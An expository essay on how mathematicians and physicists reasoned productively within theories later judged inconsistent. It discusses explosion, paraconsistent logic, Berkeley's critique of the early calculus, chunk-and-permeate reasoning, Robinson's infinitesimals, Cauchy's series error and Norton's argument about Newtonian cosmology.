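# Reasoning productively inside theories that later turned out inconsistent

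## Why one contradiction should ruin a theory

In logic, a theory is a set of assumptions together with everything that follows from them. It is inconsistent if some statement and its negation both follow. Under the standard rules of logic, an inconsistent theory implies every statement its language can express, true or false, so it should be useless as a guide to what is true. Yet mathematicians and physicists have worked for long periods from assumptions that were inconsistent, or that later critics widely called inconsistent, and their successors still accept much of what they found. Philosophers and logicians who study these episodes want to know why the results were reliable.

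The usual first example is the calculus of the late seventeenth century. To find the slope of the curve y = x², its users increased x by a tiny amount, divided the resulting change in y by that amount (which makes sense only if it is not zero) and then discarded what was left of it as though it were zero. The answer, 2x, is correct, and Bangu (2014), reviewing the philosopher Peter Vickers's book *Understanding Inconsistent Science*, notes that the early calculus, taken as a procedure, never gave wrong results. But if the tiny amount really was both zero and not zero, standard logic would have let mathematicians derive a slope of 3x or 17 just as well, which nobody did.

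### From one contradiction to every statement

A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an assumption or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A theory is trivial if every statement can be proved from its assumptions. This seems much worse than inconsistency, which requires only one pair of contradictory statements. The Brazilian logician Newton da Costa based a principle of tolerance on this difference. Carnielli and Marcos report in *A Taxonomy of C-systems* that the principle admits every mathematical theory that is not trivial. But standard logic includes a rule called explosion, by which a contradiction implies every statement. This rule makes every inconsistent theory trivial, so under standard logic da Costa's principle admits none of them.

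The derivation of explosion takes four lines. Let A be "12 × 12 = 144", and let B be any statement, such as "this bridge can carry a thousand trains". Suppose A and not-A both follow from the assumptions.

1. A.
2. A or B (from line 1).
3. Not-A.
4. Hence B (from lines 2 and 3).

Line 2 uses addition, the rule that any statement can be joined to an established one with "or", because an "or" statement needs only one true part. Line 4 uses disjunctive syllogism, which derives B from "A or B" and "not-A". People use this rule daily. If the keys are in the coat or in the car, and they are not in the coat, then they are in the car. The four lines work for any B, so the same steps would prove that the bridge collapses under a bicycle.

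The argument is usually named after the twentieth-century logician C. I. Lewis, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered it in the twelfth century. No ancient logician seems to have endorsed explosion, and the Cologne School argued against it in the late fifteenth century by rejecting disjunctive syllogism. It became standard only towards the end of the nineteenth century, when Boole, Frege and others gave logic a mathematical form. So Newton and Leibniz worked before explosion was the accepted view, while Frege, whose own system of arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent, helped to establish it. The puzzle remains, though, because if explosion is valid now, it was also valid in the seventeenth century, whatever people then thought about logic.

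The dispute over whether this argument is valid centres on disjunctive syllogism. In the case of the keys, someone has a reason to believe "coat or car" that does not depend on the coat alone, so ruling out the coat leaves the car. In the four lines above, the only reason for "A or B" was A, so a sceptic can object that once line 3 contradicts A, nothing supports B. Defenders of explosion reply that an argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. A and not-A are never true together, so the argument meets this definition. Medieval logicians, including Abelard, also considered a stricter test, that the premises must already contain the meaning of the conclusion. Explosion fails this test. Standard logic uses the looser one, and logicians who want to avoid explosion have to change at least one rule of inference. The resulting logics are called paraconsistent.

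Resolving never to use explosion is not enough. Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested roughly this in his 1939 Cambridge lectures on the foundations of mathematics, saying that if a contradiction turns up, we should draw no conclusions from it. Alan Turing, who attended the lectures, objected that one could still derive any statement without the rule, as *Contradictions and falling bridges* (Matthíasson, 2020) recounts. The four lines show how, since they use only addition and disjunctive syllogism. In arithmetic even those two rules are unnecessary. If a calculation gives 12 × 12 = 144 in one place and 12 × 12 = 145 in another, then 144 = 145. Subtracting 144 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying both sides by any number n gives 0 = n. Every number then equals zero, so all numbers are equal, and an engineer could derive any value for a safe load.

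Nobody deliberately uses a contradiction to prove an unrelated claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* repeats an example from the philosopher Mark Colyvan, who in 2008 imagined a very short proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a then-open conjecture about the zeros of a certain function. In the proof, the set of all sets that are not members of themselves both is and is not a member of itself, and therefore the hypothesis is true. A journal would reject this without sending it to a referee. The rejection would reflect mathematicians' good sense, but it would not identify a faulty step, because standard logic counts the proof as valid given the assumptions about sets that produce the contradiction.

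### False theories, inconsistent theories and theories in conflict

A theory can be false but consistent. "All swans are white" is false, because some swans are black, but no contradiction follows from it. It is easy to see why a false theory like this is still useful when it is nearly right. Most swans are white, so a birdwatcher can rely on the theory most of the time, and one who sees a black swan learns exactly where it fails.

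An inconsistent theory is false too on the standard view, since its assumptions cannot all be true, but Karl Popper thought it had a worse fault. Šešelja (2017), in *Scientific Pluralism and Inconsistency Toleration*, quotes him as writing that "a self-contradictory system is uninformative", since any conclusion we please can be derived from it. Observation cannot correct such a theory in the ordinary way, because the theory implies whatever the astronomer sees, along with its opposite. Norton (1992), in *A Paradox in Newtonian Gravitation Theory*, calls the result anarchy, because a physicist could validly derive any planetary orbit from an inconsistent theory of gravitation, including a square or hexagonal one. To explain the theory's success, it is no longer enough to show that the theory is nearly right; one also has to explain why the physicist derived an elliptical orbit and not a square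 one.

Two theories can also conflict with each other, and the standard current example is general relativity and quantum field theory. At least one theory in such a pair must be false, but each may be consistent on its own, and physicists can use each in its own domain without risking explosion. The risk arises when somebody reasons from assumptions of both theories together, because the combined assumptions form a single inconsistent theory. Bartolo Alegre (2021), in *Inconsistency in empirical sciences*, distinguishes these conflicts (theory against observation, theory against theory, theory against itself) and notes that on the traditional account only the last makes a theory trivial.

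The boundaries of a theory are harder to draw in real science. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, electrons circle the nucleus without radiating energy. Classical electrodynamics requires any accelerating charge to radiate, and a circling electron is accelerating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the classical equations as an integral part of Bohr's theory, which makes the theory inconsistent. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whom Šešelja also quotes, describes the same clash as one between Bohr's model and a separate theory. Ernest Rutherford, writing in 1923, called Bohr's theory consistent. Vickers, in *Theory Flexibility and Inconsistency in Science*, argues that such disputes are mostly about how to use the word "theory", and that nobody needs to settle them. He advises writing down the particular assumptions that clash and then asking how scientists were committed to them.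 A contradiction is serious if a whole community believed the clashing statements, but probably not if they were simplifications adopted for convenience by people who believed none of them.

Following this advice reduces the number of theories that count as inconsistent. By Bangu's count, only two of the cases in Vickers's book are inconsistent in the strict sense. The clearer one is a contradiction that Wolfgang Pauli derived from Bohr's postulates and a principle of Paul Ehrenfest's, and the other is one reading of Newtonian cosmology. Claims that a famous theory was inconsistent therefore deserve suspicion. Still, explosion would lead one to expect no such cases in successful science, and the count does not cover Frege's logic, where the contradiction is beyond dispute.

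### Hidden and open contradictions

A contradiction may follow from a set of assumptions for a long time before anybody derives it. Call it hidden while the people using the assumptions have not noticed it, and open once they know of it and carry on working with the assumptions anyway. Physicists have done both with the same theory. Norton finds some who derived results in Newtonian cosmology apparently unaware that it was inconsistent, possibly including Newton, and others who knew and ignored the unwanted conclusions. (A third group could not tolerate the contradiction and altered the assumptions.)

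When a contradiction in a theory is known, the theory's users can tell which statements clash. They can keep those statements out of the same argument, distrust any conclusion that depends on both, or check such a conclusion by another route. They may not do this in a principled way, and Norton finds it far from clear how the physicists who knew of the problem avoided anarchy.

Being careful doesn't help when a contradiction is hidden, because each step follows from the one before by a rule that everyone accepts, and no line looks different from a line in a sound proof. Turing's second objection to Wittgenstein concerned this situation. In Matthíasson's version, engineers design a bridge using a system of arithmetic that happens to be inconsistent. In their very long calculations, they derive 12 × 12 = 144 in one place and a statement equivalent to its denial in another. They intend to draw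 nothing from a contradiction, but they do not see that they have one. They use both results in the design, and the bridge falls down.

Wittgenstein answered that a bridge falls either because the engineers relied on a wrong natural law or because they made a mistake in calculation. The philosopher Charles Chihara sided with Turing and argued that Wittgenstein had missed a third possibility, that the engineers had followed the rules correctly but the rules were unsound. In that case they could recheck their data and retest their physics and find everything in order. Matthíasson defends Wittgenstein by arguing that if the engineers have adopted a rule against drawing arbitrary conclusions from contradictions, then they have broken it, and a sufficiently rigorous recheck will find where. This seems right, but it helps only people who already have such a rule and a reason to check whether they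 have broken it. Engineers using ordinary arithmetic and logic have no such rule, and they have little reason to check before the bridge falls.

Even careful people can take a long time to notice a contradiction. Vickers (2009), in *Was Newtonian Cosmology Really Inconsistent?*, observes that the trouble in Newtonian cosmology went unnoticed for some two hundred years, although another philosopher, David Malament, thought it was hard to miss. Vickers asks what it was about the science and the scientific community that kept people from seeing it, and remarks that philosophers have neglected such questions in favour of asking what to do about a contradiction once it is known.

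A computer cannot entirely take over the search for contradictions either. It can list the consequences of a set of assumptions, and given unlimited time it will find a contradiction if there is one. If there is none, the list may never end, and the lack of a contradiction so far never shows that none will come. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of standard logic, whether it is a logical truth. It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every set of assumptions, whether it is contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a practical consequence for databases, where entries from different sources often conflict: methods for removing contradictions do not guarantee consistency, and a contradiction they miss can produce spurious answers to queries.

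### What a consistent theory cannot prove

A proof that their assumptions never lead to a contradiction would let mathematicians stop worrying about hidden ones, which no search can do. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that such proofs have a limit. His second incompleteness theorem applies to theories that contain a certain amount of elementary arithmetic and whose assumptions a mechanical procedure can recognise. If such a theory is consistent, no proof within the theory can establish that.

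In outline, Gödel's proof assigns numbers to statements and proofs, so that a claim about what a theory can prove becomes a claim about numbers, which the theory itself can express. One such claim is "There is no proof of 0 = 1", written Con here, for consistency. Gödel also constructed an arithmetical statement G that is true exactly when the theory has no proof of G, and he showed that a consistent theory cannot prove G. This last piece of reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside the theory, which therefore proves "if Con, then G". A consistent theory therefore cannot prove Con, since it would then prove G as well. An inconsistent theory does prove Con, because by explosion it proves everything, so a theory's proof of its own consistency would not show that it is consistent.

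The theorem applies to ZFC, the axioms for sets from which mathematicians can derive all of ordinary mathematics, but it gives no reason to suspect that ZFC is inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the result limits what a system can prove about itself, and that for many theories there is a conclusive argument for consistency from outside. ZFC, for instance, proves that the usual axioms for the whole numbers are consistent. But a proof that ZFC is consistent has to use something that ZFC does not supply, and stronger assumptions are unlikely to reassure someone who doubts ZFC. Mathematicians today have good reasons for confidence in ZFC, probably much better ones than Frege had for confidence in his system before anyone found the contradiction in it. But like Frege, they cannot rule out a hidden contradiction from inside the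 theory they use.

For any theory that turned out to be inconsistent, or that people say was, we first need to establish which assumptions contradicted each other and whether anyone relied on all of them at once. We then need to ask which results survived, and whether they follow from a consistent fragment, meaning a part of the theory from which no contradiction follows. If they do, their reliability is much less mysterious, but we still need to explain what kept the reasoners away from the contradiction. It could have been a habit, a rule, their knowledge of the subject, or simply that nobody had occasion to combine the conflicting statements. Finally, we need to ask what was lost when somebody found the contradiction, and who had been relying on the theory until then.

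## The infinitesimal calculus of Newton and Leibniz

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each developed calculus in the second half of the seventeenth century. It gave mathematicians general rules for finding the tangent to a curve and the area under it, problems that had mostly required a different method for each curve. Students still learn these rules. Any contradiction was in the argument used to justify them.

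### Dividing by the increment and then discarding it

Newton pictured a variable x as flowing, like a point moving along a line. He called the speed of the flow its fluxion and wrote o for the tiny amount by which x grows in a moment. To compare the growth of x² with that of x, let x become x + o. Then x² becomes

(x + o)² = x² + 2xo + o²,

so it has grown by 2xo + o². Dividing by o gives 2x + o. Newton then let the increment vanish, which leaves 2x. His *Quadrature of Curves* has the same argument for any power xⁿ. After the division the first term is nxⁿ⁻¹ and every later term contains o, so only the first term remains when o vanishes.

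Leibniz wrote dx for an infinitely small difference in x. When x grows by dx, x² grows by 2x dx + (dx)², and he discarded (dx)² because it is infinitely small even compared with 2x dx. The Marquis de l'Hôpital's 1696 textbook treats the product of two variables the same way. When x and y grow by dx and dy, xy grows by x dy + y dx + dx dy, and l'Hôpital dropped the last term.

The calculation gives the slope of the tangent only if o is nonzero during the division and discarded afterwards. Setting o to zero at the start gives 0/0, which has no definite value, because neither quantity has grown. Keeping o throughout gives 2x + o, the slope of a line that cuts the curve at two points.

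### Berkeley's objection

In *The Analyst* (1734), the philosopher and clergyman George Berkeley attacked both versions. He wanted to show that mathematicians who rejected the mysteries of religion accepted equally obscure ones in their own subject. He told them he had "no Controversy about your Conclusions, but only about your Logic and Method".

Berkeley's objection starts from a lemma. If a proof rejects one of its assumptions in favour of a contrary one, it must also give up everything it derived from the first. Newton assumes that o is something so that he can divide by it, and he reaches 2x + o. He then supposes that o is nothing but keeps the 2x, which he could not have reached without the first assumption. Berkeley allowed mathematicians to make either assumption, but anyone who switches has to begin the proof again, and a proof that begins with o equal to nothing never arrives at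 2x. *Is mathematical history written by the victors?* (2013) puts his charge in modern terms as asserting both dx ≠ 0 and dx = 0.

Newton had written that in mathematics even the smallest errors are not to be neglected, so Berkeley could quote him against anyone who argued that o is too small to matter. Berkeley also said that getting right answers every time does not prove the rules are sound, since a true conclusion can come from false premises or a bad inference.

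Newton gave another argument in the *Principia* that seems to avoid discarding anything. He measured the growth of a product from half a step before to half a step after. For x² this gives (x + o/2)² − (x − o/2)², which is exactly 2xo. Berkeley protested that the true growth is what x² gains when x grows by the whole step, which is 2xo + o². He thought Newton had plainly started half a step back to get rid of the o², with no obvious justification. The method is limited in any case, because applying it directly to x³ leaves an extra o³/4.

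If o really were both zero and not zero, a logic that tolerates contradictions would not be enough to rescue the calculus. McKubre-Jordens and Weber, in *Real Analysis in Paraconsistent Logic*, give an argument, credited to the logician Dunn, that never uses explosion. It can be applied to o. Since o is not zero, o/o = 1. Since o is zero, o/o = 0/o = 0. Therefore 1 = 0, and every number equals every other. Heyninck, Verdée and Heeffer (2017), in *Handling Inconsistencies in the Early Calculus*, formally reconstructed the early calculus with a weaker negation than the standard one, and the theory still became trivial.

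So something besides a tolerant logic must have kept the contradiction from leading mathematicians to answers other than 2x. The order of the steps is the obvious candidate, because nobody set o to zero and then divided by it. The contradiction was also known, at least after 1734. Colyvan's *Applying inconsistent mathematics* contrasts the early calculus, where the inconsistency was apparent, with early set theory.

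### Two errors that cancel

Berkeley still had to explain why a faulty argument gave correct answers. He thought mathematicians were making two equal and opposite errors that cancelled, and he worked this out for the tangent to a parabola.

The curve y² = x passes through the point (1, 1), where its tangent has slope ½. When x increases by 0.1, the curve rises by √1.1 − 1, or about 0.0488, while the tangent rises by 0.05. The tangent is then about 0.0012 above the curve.

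The first mistake is to treat a short piece of the curve as if it were straight and lay along the tangent. Someone who does this uses the curve's rise, dy, where the tangent's rise is needed, and so uses a number that is 0.0012 too small. The second mistake comes in calculating dy. Putting the increased quantities into the equation of the curve gives (y + dy)² = x + dx, and subtracting y² = x leaves

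2y dy + dy² = dx.

The rules of the calculus discard dy², which gives dy = dx/2y = 0.05. The curve rises by 0.0488, so this value is too large by 0.0012. The excess is the discarded term divided by 2y, or 0.0488²/2.

The match is exact. Dividing the displayed equation by 2y gives dy + dy²/2y = dx/2y, where the right-hand side is the tangent's rise. The curve's rise plus the discarded quantity therefore equals the tangent's rise, whatever the size of the step. Berkeley pointed out that the step could be a foot or a yard long.

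He calculated the subtangent, the distance along the axis from where the tangent crosses it to the point directly below the point of tangency. In this example the true value is 2. Making only the first mistake gives 0.1/0.0488, or about 2.05. Making only the second gives about 1.95, and making both gives 2.

Berkeley knew where the parabola's tangent lay without using the calculus, because Apollonius had proved in antiquity that the subtangent is twice x. His explanation is weak because checking that the errors cancel requires already knowing the tangent, and the calculus was most useful for curves whose tangents nobody knew. Douglas Jesseph, who edited *The Analyst* in 1992, notes that Berkeley had no argument that the errors cancel in every application. Jesseph also finds gaps in Berkeley's further examples, in one of which Berkeley assumed without proof that the two errors were equal.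 The historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness has argued that the parabola argument extends to any function with a Taylor series (an expansion in powers of the increment). After Berkeley, Lazare Carnot tried to base the whole calculus on compensating errors.

The errors in the parabola example do cancel, but mathematicians had not noticed this, so it cannot have been the reason for their confidence. Berkeley also drew a more general conclusion, which has lasted better. He wrote that when an accurate result comes from inaccurate premises, it holds because of "some other Principles which perhaps the Demonstrator himself never knew or thought of". Much of the later work on the calculus has been an attempt to identify those principles.

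### Keeping the two suppositions apart

Brown and Priest (2004), in *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I*, proposed that the early users of the calculus kept the clashing assumptions in separate compartments, or chunks, and carried only certain results between them. Each chunk can use standard logic, including the rule that a contradiction implies every statement (explosion), because the rule does no harm as long as each chunk stays consistent.

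Bergstra and Bethke (2014), in *Note on paraconsistency and reasoning about fractions*, give the exact definition. Start with an inconsistent set of assumptions Γ. A chunk and permeate structure on Γ has three parts:

- a covering, which is a collection of chunks Γ₁, Γ₂ and so on, each consistent, that between them contain every assumption in Γ;
- a permeability relation ρ, which gives for each pair of chunks j and i the set ρ(j, i) of statements that may pass from j to i;
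- one chunk that serves as the output.

The reasoning then proceeds in stages. Let Cᵢ(0) be everything that follows from Γᵢ. Then Cᵢ(n+1) is everything that follows from Cᵢ(n) together with the statements that other chunks may send to chunk i, which are those in both Cⱼ(n) and ρ(j, i) for some chunk j. A statement is a conclusion of the whole structure if it is in the output chunk at some stage.

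Bergstra and Bethke's own example is school arithmetic. One rule for adding fractions gives ½ + ½ = 2/2, and another gives 4/4. The two fractions are equal, so if every fraction has a definite numerator, then 2 = 4. They solve this by putting the rules about numerators and denominators in one chunk and keeping them out of the chunk where 2/2 and 4/4 are equal.

The calculus also needs two chunks, a source and a target, with the target as output. Write D(f) for the derivative of f. The source contains ordinary algebra, the assumption o ≠ 0 and the definition

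D(f) = (f(x + o) − f(x)) / o.

The target contains ordinary algebra and the assumption o = 0. Only equations of the form D(f) = g, where g contains no division by o, may pass into it. The derivative of x² is then calculated as follows.

1. In the source, D(x²) = ((x + o)² − x²)/o = (2xo + o²)/o.
2. Still in the source, o ≠ 0 permits the division, so D(x²) = 2x + o.
3. This equation has the permitted form and passes to the target.
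4. In the target o = 0, so D(x²) = 2x.

The assumption o ≠ 0 is not passed to the target, so the target never contains both it and its negation. The ban on leftover divisions is necessary because without it the equation in line 1 could also pass, and the target would contain D(x²) = 0/0. The same steps for x³ would give D(x³) = 0/0. The two derivatives would then be equal, so 2x = 3x² for every x, which gives 2 = 3 at x = 1.

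A short proof shows that the procedure is safe for polynomials. Suppose the source yields two answers for the same derivative, g and h, both polynomials in x and o. The source's only assumption about o is that it is not zero, so g and h must agree for every non-zero value of o. Two polynomials that agree at infinitely many values agree everywhere, so g and h also agree at o = 0. Setting o to zero therefore never gives the target two different answers. This seems to me the plainest explanation of why nobody derived a slope of 3x, and it does not rely on a contradiction.

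For other functions, the guarantee has to come from somewhere else. Brown and Priest asked which restrictions on the flow of information would keep every chunk consistent. In *Localism in Logic*, Benito Monsalvo (2017) doubts that any interesting general answer exists, because too much depends on the details of each case.

Heyninck and colleagues object on both conceptual and technical grounds to chunk and permeate as an account of reasoning with inconsistent assumptions. They replace it with an adaptive logic, which permits certain steps by default and withdraws them if they cause problems. In their version, a formula may pass between chunks as long as consistency is preserved. This looks closer to the position of an eighteenth-century mathematician, who had no list of permitted equations and had to try a step and see whether it worked. However, the conclusions depend on an assumption of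 consistency that, as Church's theorem implies, no general procedure can check.

Another objection is that chunk and permeate describes how people found results without giving anyone a reason to believe them. A person who accepts a conclusion because of an argument ordinarily accepts all its premises together, which nobody could do here because the premises conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* reports the objection that the method belongs to the discovery of results, and that an argument using all its premises at once should eventually follow.

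Mortensen, one of the method's developers, shares this worry. In *Chunk and Permeate III* (2014), he, Priest and Benham extended the method to the physicist Paul Dirac's delta function, which is zero everywhere except at a single point and yet encloses an area of 1. No ordinary function can do this. In a note to the paper, Mortensen dissents from Brown and Priest and calls the method "more like a useful heuristic device than a rigorous mathematical proof technique". His evidence is that mathematicians kept looking for a consistent treatment of the delta function, and after thirty years found one in Laurent Schwartz's theory of distributions. The objection is fair when a filter has only been found to work. It has less force for polynomials, where a proof shows that the filter is safe, though in that case the justification comes from the proof.

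### Limits and Robinson's infinitesimals

Mathematicians have since found two consistent ways to get from 2x + o to 2x. The one in every modern textbook uses limits. The derivative of f at x is the number L that meets the following condition: for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that

(f(x + h) − f(x)) / h

lies within ε of L whenever h is within δ of zero but not equal to it. For x² the quotient is 2x + h. It differs from 2x by exactly the size of h, so choosing δ = ε always works. No other number meets the condition. If somebody proposes 2x + 0.01, a tolerance of 0.001 rules it out, because the quotient falls outside that tolerance for every h very close to zero.

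In this version h is never zero, so the division is always legitimate. Dropping h at the end is also legitimate, because the definition uses the number the quotient approaches, not its value at h = 0. The proof doesn't violate Berkeley's lemma, because it makes only one supposition about h and keeps it throughout.

The full definition of a limit dates from the nineteenth century, but the idea is older. Newton's "ultimate ratio" of vanishing quantities can be read as a limit. An essay on Moritz Cantor's *Vorlesungen über Geschichte der Mathematik* credits Benjamin Robins, more than the better-known Colin Maclaurin, with explaining limits systematically and consistently, and so removing the ambiguities in Newton that Berkeley had exploited.

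The other repair keeps the infinitesimals. In the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson constructed the hyperreal numbers, which include the real numbers and infinitesimals, non-zero numbers closer to zero than any positive real number. He represented each hyperreal by an infinite sequence of real numbers. The sequence 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, for example, represents an infinitesimal. A statement holds of a hyperreal if it holds at enough places in the sequence, and a device called an ultrafilter determines which collections of places are enough. Because Robinson built the hyperreals from ordinary sets, they are consistent if ordinary set theory is.

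Every finite hyperreal is infinitely close to exactly one real number, its standard part. Robinson's derivative is the standard part of the quotient (f(x + ε) − f(x))/ε, where ε is now any non-zero infinitesimal. For x² the quotient is 2x + ε, and its standard part is 2x. Here too ε is never zero, and the last step replaces 2x + ε with the nearest real number without claiming that the two are equal.

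This does not make every assumption about infinitesimals safe. *Naïve Infinitesimal Analysis* (Nugraha, McKubre-Jordens and Diener 2020) shows that combining the assumptions about the real numbers with those about the hyperreals produces a contradiction. Every non-empty set of natural numbers has a least member. The hyperreals include infinite whole numbers, and if these counted as natural numbers, there would be a least infinite one. But subtracting 1 from it leaves a smaller number that is still infinite. Robinson avoided the contradiction by limiting which statements carry over from the reals to the hyperreals. His transfer principle says that a statement in a restricted formal language is true of the real numbers exactly when it is true of the hyperreals. That language cannot express claims about all sets of numbers at once. It does include ordinary algebra, so the old calculations still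 work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Robinson's analysis takes the standard part wherever chunk and permeate moves a derivative into the chunk where infinitesimals are zero. The encyclopedia leaves open which of the two approaches explains more. Robinson's analysis and limits better explain why the results are true, since each derives the old rules from assumptions that nobody has found to conflict. Neither explains what Newton's contemporaries were thinking when they crossed out the o.

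### Whether Leibniz contradicted himself

*Leibniz's Infinitesimals* (2012) reports that Robinson believed Berkeley had exposed a real inconsistency, and McKubre-Jordens and Weber say that the original calculus was inconsistent. Several historians disagree, at least about Leibniz.

Leibniz described infinitesimals as fictions, comparable to imaginary numbers such as the square root of −1, which mathematicians used without believing that they measured anything. His transcendental law of homogeneity allowed mathematicians to drop a term that is infinitely small compared with the terms that remain. On this account, the equals sign in 2x + dx = 2x means equality up to a negligible difference, because the two sides differ by dx, which is not zero.

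Leibniz's law allows a term to be dropped only if it is negligible "in comparison with the terms that remain". Without that restriction, someone using the weaker equality could write dx = 2dx, since both are negligible beside an ordinary number, then divide by dx and get 1 = 2. The law forbids this because the difference between dx and 2dx is not negligible beside dx. *Leibniz's Laws of Continuity and Homogeneity* (2012) concludes that, with this restriction, his system was free of contradiction. Berkeley's charge depends on the statement dx = 0, which Leibniz did not have to assert. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) is harsher on Berkeley and finds the logical flaw in *The Analyst* itself.

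Historians still argue about what Leibniz meant by calling infinitesimals fictions. Arthur, in *Leibniz's syncategorematic infinitesimals*, reads them as shorthand for finite quantities that can be made as small as one likes, which would bring Leibniz close to the concept of a limit. Katz, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2024), in *Leibniz on Bodies and Infinities*, contest evidence others draw from one of his letters and offer their own account of the fictions. On both readings dx is never zero, so the question of consistency does not depend on which is right.

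But Leibniz's followers were less careful, and his talk of fictions shocked them. Vickers cites a 1691 essay in which Johann Bernoulli, one of the ablest of them, wrote that adding an infinitely small quantity to another quantity does not increase it. Taken literally, this means that x + dx = x, and subtracting x from both sides gives dx = 0. But Bernoulli also needed to divide by dx, which is impossible if dx is zero. If anyone held the contradictory beliefs that Berkeley described, it was probably mathematicians like Bernoulli.

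Vickers doubts that the early calculus should be the standard example of an inconsistent theory. As a procedure, it consists of dividing by o and then deleting any terms that still contain o. Instructions assert nothing, so they cannot contradict each other as statements can. Most users needed only the procedure, and they could disagree about its justification, or have none, and still get the same answers. This seems to explain why the disagreement did so little harm. But it does not show that the justifications were consistent, and 1 = 0 follows from Bernoulli's principle when the principle is used as a premise.

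### Cauchy's theorem and Abel's exception

Reasoning with infinitesimals sometimes led to false results. The best-known example is from Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who did as much as anyone to make the calculus rigorous. In his *Cours d'analyse* of 1821, he wrongly stated that if an infinite series of continuous functions converges at every point, its sum is also continuous.

In 1826 the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel pointed out an exception:

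sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − ¼ sin 4x + …

Between −π and π the series adds up to x/2, so just before x = π the sum is close to π/2, or about 1.57. At π every term is zero, so the sum is zero, and just after π it is close to −1.57. The sum is therefore discontinuous at π even though every term is continuous, which contradicts Cauchy's theorem.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Continuity and Infinitesimals*, Cauchy defined continuity in terms of infinitesimals, much as mathematicians did in the late eighteenth century. A function is continuous if an infinitely small change in x produces an infinitely small change in its value. To prove that a convergent series of continuous functions has a continuous sum, Cauchy split the series into its first n terms and a remainder. The first n terms form a continuous function, so an infinitely small change in x changes their sum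 infinitely little. The remainder is infinitely small if n is large enough, so the whole sum also changes infinitely little.

The mistake is in "large enough". The number of terms needed depends on x, and in Abel's series it grows without limit as x approaches π. At a distance of 1/n from π, the remainder after n terms is about 0.62 for every large n, so no fixed number of terms makes the remainder small at every point near π. Later mathematicians repaired the theorem by requiring uniform convergence, which means that for any given tolerance, the same number of terms is enough at every point.

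The contradiction that troubled Berkeley did not cause Cauchy's mistake, since his proof never treats a quantity as both zero and not zero. One can make the same mistake with limits, by confusing "for every point some number of terms is enough" with "some number of terms is enough for every point". Infinitesimals may have made the mistake easier to overlook, since calling the remainder "infinitely small" doesn't specify how many terms that took. But they can also express the correction, which is to require the remainder to be infinitely small at the hyperreal points infinitely close to π as well as at the real points. Abel's series fails this condition, and Cauchy's theorem is true under it.

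## Newton's gravitation in an infinite universe

Cauchy went wrong over a sum of infinitely many terms. Newton's theory of gravitation leads to such a sum if the universe is infinite, because infinitely many bodies pull on each body. Newton discussed this with the theologian Richard Bentley in letters in 1692 and 1693. By then, according to *Dark energy in quantum field theory* (2023), he was inclined to believe in an infinite universe with evenly spread stars. The letters discuss the argument that a particle in such a universe has an infinite quantity of matter on every side, so it is attracted equally in all directions and stays at rest. Newton also concluded that the net force was zero. In the 1890s the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger showed that Newton's law does not give this answer.

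### A force of any size in any direction

Norton's version of the problem, published a century after Seeliger's, needs almost no mathematics. It has three assumptions:

- Newton's three laws of motion hold.
- Any two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant.
- Matter fills infinite Euclidean space with the same average density ρ everywhere.

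The last assumption requires only that equal volumes contain equal amounts of matter if they are large enough, so it allows for stars with gaps between them.

The argument also uses two theorems that follow from the inverse-square law. A uniform ball pulls on a mass at or beyond its surface as if all its matter were at its centre. A uniform hollow shell exerts no net force on a mass inside it. Norton proves the second theorem using lines of force, which run in the direction of the pull, never cross and can end only on a mass. By symmetry, any lines inside the shell would have to run straight to its centre. But there is no mass at the centre for them to end on, so there are no lines, and therefore no force, inside the shell.

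Now place a test mass anywhere in the universe. Pick any other point, at a distance R, and draw the sphere around it that passes through the test mass. Divide the rest of the universe into shells around the same centre. The test mass is inside every one of these shells, so none of them exerts a net force on it. Only the ball is left. Its mass is (4/3)πR³ρ, and the force on each unit of the test mass is

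G × (4/3)πR³ρ / R² = (4/3)πGρR,

directed towards the chosen centre. Doubling R gives the ball eight times the mass and reduces the pull of each unit of that mass to a quarter, so the force doubles. A centre to the left of the test mass gives a force to the left, and a centre to the right gives a force to the right. Since the universe has room for a sphere of any size, one can derive any force one likes. Norton concluded that the theory is inconsistent, because it implies both that the force is F and that it is something else.

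### A sum with no value

Malament (1995), in *Is Newtonian Cosmology Really Inconsistent?*, was not convinced. In a passage that Vickers quotes, he called Norton's argument "just a vivid demonstration of non-convergence" and compared it with the sum

1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …

This is Grandi's series, whose value mathematicians argued about in the late seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Pairing the terms as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … gives 0. Pairing them as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … gives 1. Taking three of the 1s first, and then pairing each −1 with the next unused 1, gives 1 + 1 + 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + …, which is 3. In the modern view, the series has no value and none of these groupings is legitimate. Norton's ball and shells are also a grouping, which turns the sum of all the pulls into F + 0 + 0 + …. If the original sum has no value, the theory gives no force at all, rather than two different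 forces.

If we divide the space around the test mass into thin shells of equal thickness, and each shell into a right half and a left half, a shell twice as far away contains four times as much matter, but each piece of it pulls a quarter as hard. Every half-shell therefore pulls toward its own side with the same force, whatever its distance. Adding the pulls of right and left halves alternately gives that force multiplied by 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ….

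Malament's objection shows that the sphere argument does not prove that the theory implies two different forces. In his reply, *The Force of Newtonian Cosmology*, Norton adds the assumption that a unique gravitational force acts on the test mass. The sum provides no such force, so the enlarged set of assumptions is inconsistent. Vickers argues that Norton's assumption was already part of the theory, so it was not added just to get a contradiction. Under Newton's first law, a body stays at rest or moves uniformly in a straight line unless a force acts on it, so the force on it must be either zero or some other definite value.

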